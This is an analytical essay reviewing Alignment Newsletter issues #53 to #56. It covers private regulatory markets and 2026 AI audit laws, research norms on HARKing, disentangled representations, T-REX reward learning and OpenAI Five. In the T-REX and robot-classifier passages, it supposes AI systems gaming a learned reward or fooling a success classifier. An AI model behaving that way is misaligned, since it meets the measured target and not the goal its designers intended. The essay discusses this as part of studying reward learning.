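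Clark and Hadfield also discussed the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The American aviation authority had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying its aircraft. Government investigators had already found that such arrangements were weakly supervised. One inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people doing certification work, had reviewed the work of nine in a year. Oversight concentrated on checklists and minor paperwork errors, and the use of Cihon's checklist could become similarly superficial. An independent regulator would not have answered to Boeing's managers, but it would still have had Boeing as a customer, probably its largest.

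Clark and Hadfield were more hopeful about a scheme for medical devices, in which one private audit can satisfy the regulators of five countries and officials audit the auditors. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. But manufacturers have reason to prefer one audit to five, and Clark and Hadfield said it was too early to know how well the scheme worked.

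### Rules without trial and error

Shah could see how both proposals would apply to self-driving cars, but he was less sure about AI alignment. If alignment is very hard and has to succeed the first time, the rules would have to prevent anyone from building a misaligned superintelligence, and do so without having been tested. In the car example, the government learns from 80 accidents which regulator is failing, which it couldn't do if the first accident were a catastrophe.

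Shah thought it more likely that people would get plenty of experience with failures that weren't catastrophic and could improve the rules as they went. He thought this partly because of Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's account of a future in which advanced AI consists of many task-specific systems instead of a single agent with its own goals. Even in that case, Shah did not yet know what rules he would choose.

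A commenter asked whether ordinary government regulation would do any better if there were only one chance, or whether no regulation would help. The commenter thought rules could still discourage companies from neglecting safety to get ahead, and that people from a leading lab's safety and policy teams would implement them better than a less informed agency. Shah, replying several months after he wrote the entry, agreed that regulation could help with racing. He said he had objected to rules that directly address the technical problem, which are particularly hard to write if there is only one chance. Rules against racing seemed much more feasible to him in any scenario. As he remembered it, Clark and Hadfield had mostly been optimistic about rules for the technical problem.

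This answer narrows Shah's objection but adds little to the case for regulatory markets. Private regulators are paid to invent technical methods that a government could not. The rules that best survive the objection are rules against racing, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. Private regulators are least useful here, because these rules need less invention and more authority over every competitor, which a government already has.

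### Google's ethics council and publication norms

Two shorter entries in #55 were about what companies do without regulation. Google had announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics, then cancelled it after a controversy. The journalist Kelsey Piper argued that the council could not have done its job anyway, because it would have met only four times a year and could only make recommendations. She thought the council and similar committees at Facebook and Microsoft had more to do with public relations than ethics. She wanted a board of insiders and outsiders that made specific, formal recommendations, with a public announcement of whether the company had followed them.

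Shah broadly agreed about the council but doubted that a board should get its power from publicity. He thought that judging a decision about AI requires technical knowledge or a long conversation with someone who has it, and the public has neither. So a board might fail to interest people in a real problem, or cause outrage over something harmless. He would have preferred a board that could start investigations leading to fines, sue Google or offer whistleblowers a way to report problems, though he had no idea whether any of this was feasible.

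On Twitter, Piper had cited OpenAI as an example of a large organisation that was at least trying to engage with these questions. She pointed to its safety and policy team, its charter and its handling of GPT-2, a language model whose full version it had withheld for fear of misuse. Shah wrote that he generally trusted OpenAI to be trying to do the right thing, partly for these reasons and partly because he knew and trusted many people who worked there. That was reasonable evidence about OpenAI in 2019, but it was evidence about particular people, who could leave, as Clark later did to co-found a competitor, Anthropic. Outsiders also had no way to check whether such trust was justified, which is the problem Shah's stronger ethics board was supposed to solve.

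The entry on publication norms also followed from GPT-2. The Partnership on AI had held a dinner with OpenAI and others to discuss when researchers should hold back risky work. The attendees didn't agree on how to review research before publication, but they did think everyone should follow the same rules. Shah agreed, because holding back a paper achieves little if another group publishes all the details a few weeks later. He expected agreement to be extremely hard to reach, except perhaps among the largest organisations. In Cihon's terms, the shared rules would have to be an enforced standard, because a lab that publishes while its rivals hold back gets the credit.

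### Private regulators and auditors in 2026

Hadfield and Clark developed their proposal further in *Regulatory Markets* (2026), which described two weaknesses in current AI regulation. Governments lack the ability to write technical requirements, so they leave the details to industry and standards bodies, which make choices that ought to belong to elected governments. For example, a 2021 ISO report offers statistical measures of bias in AI systems, but Hadfield and Clark argued that courts and legislators should decide what counts as discrimination.

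This directly challenges Cihon, who considered the influence of experts one of the main attractions of standards bodies. Cihon is more convincing on how to measure a failure rate, but "Regulatory Markets for AI Safety" makes the better case on how high a rate the public should accept.

Hadfield and Clark now say that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances. Some AI systems can be given measurable goals. Under a Chinese standard they describe, a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. It is harder to set measurable goals for catastrophic risks. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, an article for *PNAS*, Hadfield (2026) suggested the goal that an AI model should not make it easier for someone outside a government to develop a biological weapon than it already is with other tools.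 A government can't wait for attacks to show whether that goal has been met, so it would have to judge regulators by the quality of their tests. That takes much of the technical expertise that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary, which is a more specific form of Shah's 2019 objection.

Hadfield argued that private regulators are probably no more vulnerable to capture than public ones, because a regulator that fails to meet its goals loses its whole market. This depends on the government being willing to revoke licences, and the credit rating agencies are a reason for doubt. She compared her scheme to FINRA, a private body that regulates American securities brokers under government supervision. But FINRA has no competitors, so it provides no evidence on whether competition between regulators works.

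California has adopted part of the idea. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of that bill would have had the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Judges would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise. Legislators dropped both provisions. The final act, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets developers pay these organisations but forbids payments that depend on the result. A verifier may still be lenient with a customer it hopes to keep.

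The act does not require any developer to hire a verifier. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the August amendments that made this clear and removed a plan for the state to set minimum standards. California therefore has neither the government-set goal nor the requirement to hire a private regulator that a regulatory market needs.

Other legislators have considered licensing. One version of a bill in the Virginia General Assembly (2026) would have had a state agency license verifiers, but the act that passed only ordered a study of the idea. *Minnesota House Bill HF4544* (LegiPlex, 2026) would also create a licence. The closest match is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that US House members released in June 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the federal government would license and oversee verifiers, and large developers would have to hire them for audits.

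Illinois has gone furthest in making outside checks compulsory. An act signed on 6 July requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). DLA Piper adds that auditors must have relevant experience and access to all the materials they need.

A required audit differs from a regulatory market. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the act, while a private regulator would write the detailed requirements itself and could lose its licence if they didn't work. If a developer follows every rule and its system still causes serious harm, the developer can pass its audit. In a regulatory market, the harm would count against the regulator, which would have a strong reason to change its requirements.

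The newest audits have even less legal backing. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called the accord containing the promise nonbinding, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the arrangement as self-regulation. The auditors may well find problems that the companies have missed, but a company that ignores those problems would be breaking only a voluntary promise.

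## Issues #53 and #56, and the machine learning results in #54 and #55

Shah's index on LessWrong lists no comments on issue #53, from 18 April, and eight on issue #56. Issue #56 is titled "Should ML researchers stop running experiments before making hypotheses?" (ML stands for machine learning).

That question is about HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known. A researcher runs experiments, thinks of a hypothesis that fits the results, and presents it as if it had come first. A few weeks before #56, Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019) argued in *HARK Side of Deep Learning* that HARKing was a recurring problem in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. They blamed fierce competition and pressure to publish positive results.

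### How trial and error produces a false result

Gencoglu and colleagues described a routine that researchers jokingly call grad student descent, after gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network. Several graduate students try changes to an existing system without any particular theory. They keep whatever raises the score and continue in that direction until the improvement is large enough to publish, and then they come up with an explanation.

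Suppose a student tries 20 changes, none of which helps, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking like a significant improvement by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the student retests one of the lucky changes on fresh data, it has a 5% chance of passing again. The second test therefore cuts the chance of publishing a false result from 64% to about 3%.

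Researchers can easily reach 20 attempts without noticing. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out that they can also choose the performance measure or the data set after seeing the results. Testing five versions of a method with two measures on two data sets gives 20 comparisons, though these would not be fully independent.

In this example, the false positive comes from making many attempts and picking the best one. The student invents the hypothesis afterwards, which is why *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) disputes the common view that HARKing raises the rate of false positives. The psychologist Norbert Kerr, whose 1998 article on HARKing is the standard reference, worried instead that researchers would build a theory to explain an effect that did not exist.

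*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* goes further and denies that HARKing makes such errors more harmful, partly because someone who openly explains a result after the fact can also build a theory on a false positive. This is less convincing. A reader who knows about all 20 attempts can ask for stronger evidence. For instance, requiring each change to pass a test with a 0.25% false positive rate brings the overall chance of a false result back to about 5%. A reader who hears only about the successful attempt doesn't know that any correction is needed.

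### The evidence from deep learning

Gencoglu and colleagues described their paper as a discussion by insiders and did not measure how common HARKing was. But some of the research they cited shows how a wrong explanation can survive. In neural architecture search, for example, a program designs the network instead of a person. Papers credited their good results to sophisticated search methods, but two later comparisons found that random search did about as well, so those methods were apparently not the reason for the results.

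Their evidence on overused test sets is weaker. Researchers are supposed to keep a test set aside until the end, but when a whole field competes on the same one, its methods will gradually adapt to it. When a group built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small images, the accuracy of several models fell by 4 to 15%. Years of trial and error on the old images could explain the drop. But a similar study of the larger ImageNet collection suggested that models did worse because the new images were slightly harder, which could happen even if nobody had reused a test set.

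Gencoglu and colleagues also complained that researchers seldom publish negative results, so other groups waste time on ideas that have already failed. Some of those ideas may be good ones that failed because of a poor implementation, which nobody can discover if the attempt is never published.

Their remedy was results-blind review:

1. The researchers submit a hypothesis and a plan for testing it.
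2. Reviewers suggest improvements to the experiments and decide whether to accept the paper.
3. The researchers run the experiments.
4. The journal or conference publishes the paper whatever the results.

This removes the reward for finding a positive result. Gencoglu and colleagues accepted that it would not suit all machine learning research, mostly because good reviewers are scarce.

### Shah's view of experiments and hypotheses

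Shah saw a different problem with preregistering experiments, or committing to them in advance. He told a reader that almost all machine learning experiments will replicate, in the sense that running the same code again usually gives the same results. He wanted to know whether a theory held in other settings, and he expected the preregistered experiments to be too similar to the researchers' earlier ones to show this. In research on people, a repeated study always differs a little by accident, which provides a small check on whether the result is general, but a computer can repeat an experiment without any such differences.

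The reader replied that a useful principle should be testable with something other than the same program. Shah agreed, but said that a useless result could often pass such a test too, because someone could build a new environment that happened to suit the algorithm. The choice of the second environment therefore matters a good deal, and it would help if someone with no stake in the result chose it.

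Shah still thought it mattered whether the hypothesis came first. In another discussion he compared two researchers, Alice and Bob. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 possible hypotheses and that any result will fit ten of them. Alice runs the experiment, then thinks of one hypothesis that fits, so she has a one in ten chance of being right. Bob chooses his hypothesis first, and the result fits it. A hypothesis chosen at random would fit only 1% of the time, so Bob probably had good reasons for his choice.

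Bob's success therefore reflects what he knew beforehand more than it reflects the experiment. If 100 researchers each pick a hypothesis at random, about one of them will get a result that fits, and that person has the same one in ten chance of being right as Alice. When only the successful researcher publishes, readers can't tell a lucky guess from a well-founded one. Advance predictions are much more informative if researchers also publish the failed ones, which is a good argument for the last step of results-blind review.

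The other person in the discussion asked whether an excellent researcher could be trusted to explain results after the fact, and mentioned Einstein, who apparently had the same data as other physicists. Shah accepted that relativity didn't fit his account, since most of the work was thinking of the hypothesis, though he considered it an exception. He would pay a little more attention to a good researcher's explanation but would still want an experiment to confirm it.

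Years later, Shah described the same thing in his own research. He could think of only two of his AI papers whose results he could have predicted from the first algorithm he tried. He said finished papers make results look much more predictable because authors write the introduction after they know what happened. For example, if an algorithm was meant to reach higher scores in Atari games but only learned faster, the introduction will be about how quickly humans learn.

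He also gave an example of how easily people can explain a result they have just seen. While working on a method for inferring people's preferences from the state of their surroundings, he showed colleagues at CHAI some results that had surprised him. After some thought, many of them told him why he should have expected those results. But one of the calculations was unreliable in this setting, and once he and his co-authors corrected it, the results matched his original prediction.

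Results-blind review would have suited such a project badly, because reviewers would have approved a plan for an algorithm that didn't yet work. So the answer to the question in #56 is probably no. Researchers can experiment freely while they look for an idea, if they say so and then test the idea on something new. Later proposals are similar. One is to treat most machine learning experiments as exploratory rather than as confirmation of a theory. Another, from 2025, is for conferences to add a track for refutations and critiques, because reviewers have too little incentive to catch every weak paper beforehand.

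HARKing also affects how much readers can rely on the newsletter. Shah said he often left experiments out of his summaries because they usually showed only that the idea had worked. This made the summaries shorter, but readers got the paper's explanation with little of the evidence they would need to doubt it.

### Disentangled representations and random seeds

Issue #55 had just reported a study of how much luck can affect a result. Cody Wild summarised a blog post on disentangled representations by Olivier Bachem of Google, and the paper behind it. A neural network represents an image as a list of numbers. The representation is disentangled if each number corresponds to one real feature, such as an object's size or colour. Many researchers hoped that networks could learn such representations from unlabelled images.

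Bachem and colleagues proved that this is impossible without some built-in assumption about the data. Suppose size and colour are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Call them z₁ and z₂, and define two new quantities:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The variables u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curve, but each mixes size with colour. A model that generates images from u₁ and u₂ can produce exactly the same images, equally often, as one that uses z₁ and z₂. It is therefore impossible to tell from unlabelled images alone, however many there are, which pair is the real one, so a method that finds size and colour must rely on something besides those images.

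The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models. Each method has a setting for how strongly it pushes the numbers to be independent of one another. Changing the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training, affected the results at least as much as changing this setting. The experiments also cast doubt on whether disentangled representations help a model learn new tasks, which had been one of the main reasons for wanting them. Researchers could not tell whether a representation was disentangled without already knowing the true features.

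Wild called the study a valuable injection of realism. The study also bears on Shah's guess that machine learning researchers rarely tailor results to a particular seed. Suppose two methods are equally good and their scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 runs will be almost two points above the average, so a researcher who compares their own best run with a rival's typical run will find a large improvement that doesn't exist. The study showed that researchers in this area could easily do this, but not that they were doing it.

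### Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

In #54, Wild summarised T-REX, a method by Daniel Brown, Wonjoon Goo and colleagues for learning a task from someone who performs it badly. Imitation learning copies the demonstrator, so it usually does no better. T-REX instead uses several demonstrations ranked from worst to best and infers what the better ones have more of.

A neural network assigns a reward to each moment of a demonstration. Adding these up gives each demonstration a total, R. The probability that demonstration B is better than demonstration A is then:

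P(B is better than A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If A has a total of 2 and B has a total of 5, the probability is about 95%. When the ranking puts B above A, training adjusts the network to push the probability closer to 100%. A second system then learns to act by trial and error, using the network's output as its reward.

If three demonstrations of a driving game cover one, two and three kilometres before the car crashes, the network may learn that each additional kilometre earns more reward. A system trained on that reward will then try to drive a fourth. In the paper's tests on Atari games and simulated robots, T-REX often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

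The ranking doesn't guarantee that the network has learned the intended reward. The longest drive also took the most time, so the network might reward time spent on the road, and the system could then do well by driving slowly in circles. Both this reward and the intended one explain the ranking perfectly. They differ only in situations that the demonstrations don't cover, and a system that outperforms its teacher will end up in those situations.

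Wild thought the method was clever but wasn't sure how much of its advantage over two imitation methods came from having more informative data. The doubt is fair, because T-REX had rankings that the other methods could not use, and Gencoglu and colleagues listed additional training data among the common reasons for misleading comparisons. This doubt doesn't make T-REX less useful to someone who has ranked demonstrations, but it leaves open whether the learning method itself is better. Wild also wondered whether people could reuse one set of demonstrations to teach several goals by ranking them differently for each goal.

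Shah was more interested that rankings of old recordings were enough for T-REX. An earlier method, deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, required people to compare new examples of the system's behaviour as it learned. Shah suggested that the difference between good and bad behaviour reveals more about the true reward, and he had seen something similar in his own research.

The same issue covered a robot that learned from even less. Avi Singh and colleagues gave it about ten images of a finished task, and it trained a classifier to recognise success. The robot might find ways to fool the classifier, so at regular intervals it showed a person the situation that the classifier rated most likely to be a success and asked whether the task was done. These questions target the mistakes the robot is most likely to exploit. It needed fewer than 75 of them for each task, and Wild was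 impressed by how practical that was.

### OpenAI Five and the growth of training compute

OpenAI Five was a team of AI players for Dota 2, a strategy game between two teams of five. Issue #54 reported that it had beaten the world champions 2–0. It had learned by playing against itself for the equivalent of 45,000 years, using 800 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, so the total was about 7 × 10²² operations.

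OpenAI then let anyone play against OpenAI Five online. It won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games, and so lost about 40. One team beat it ten times in a row, another three times, and two more twice each. If every game carried the same 0.6% chance of a loss, ten in a row would be practically impossible, so the first team must have found a weakness. Alex Irpan, who blogs about machine learning, had predicted that at least one team would find a reliable way to win.

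After an earlier match, Shah had made the stronger prediction that a good team would beat the system after only a few games. He thought the four teams' results partly supported this, though he acknowledged that with 7,000 games someone might have found the weakness by chance. He still expected professionals to manage it in tens or perhaps hundreds of games. He reasoned that they think in terms of a few broad strategies and can change their approach quickly, while OpenAI Five had to learn from an enormous number of examples. OpenAI's difficulty in adding new characters fits this explanation. The system could play a few of them better than 95% of humans, but it did not seem to be improving fast enough to reach a professional level.

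Shah was most surprised that OpenAI had trained the system for almost a year. Developers normally add computation by using more chips at once, so he saw such a long run as one of the last resorts. He wondered whether the trend described in OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" might be reaching its limits. "AI and Compute" had found that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months.

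He was right about that rate. If it had continued from OpenAI Five's level, training runs would have become more than a million times larger in six years. By 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs used more than 10²⁶ operations, over 1,000 times as many as OpenAI Five. Computation had therefore doubled roughly every seven months or faster, which is much slower than the old trend but still very rapid. Developers had not run out of ways to add computation in 2019. OpenAI presented GPT-3 the following year, and it used more than four times as much as OpenAI Five.
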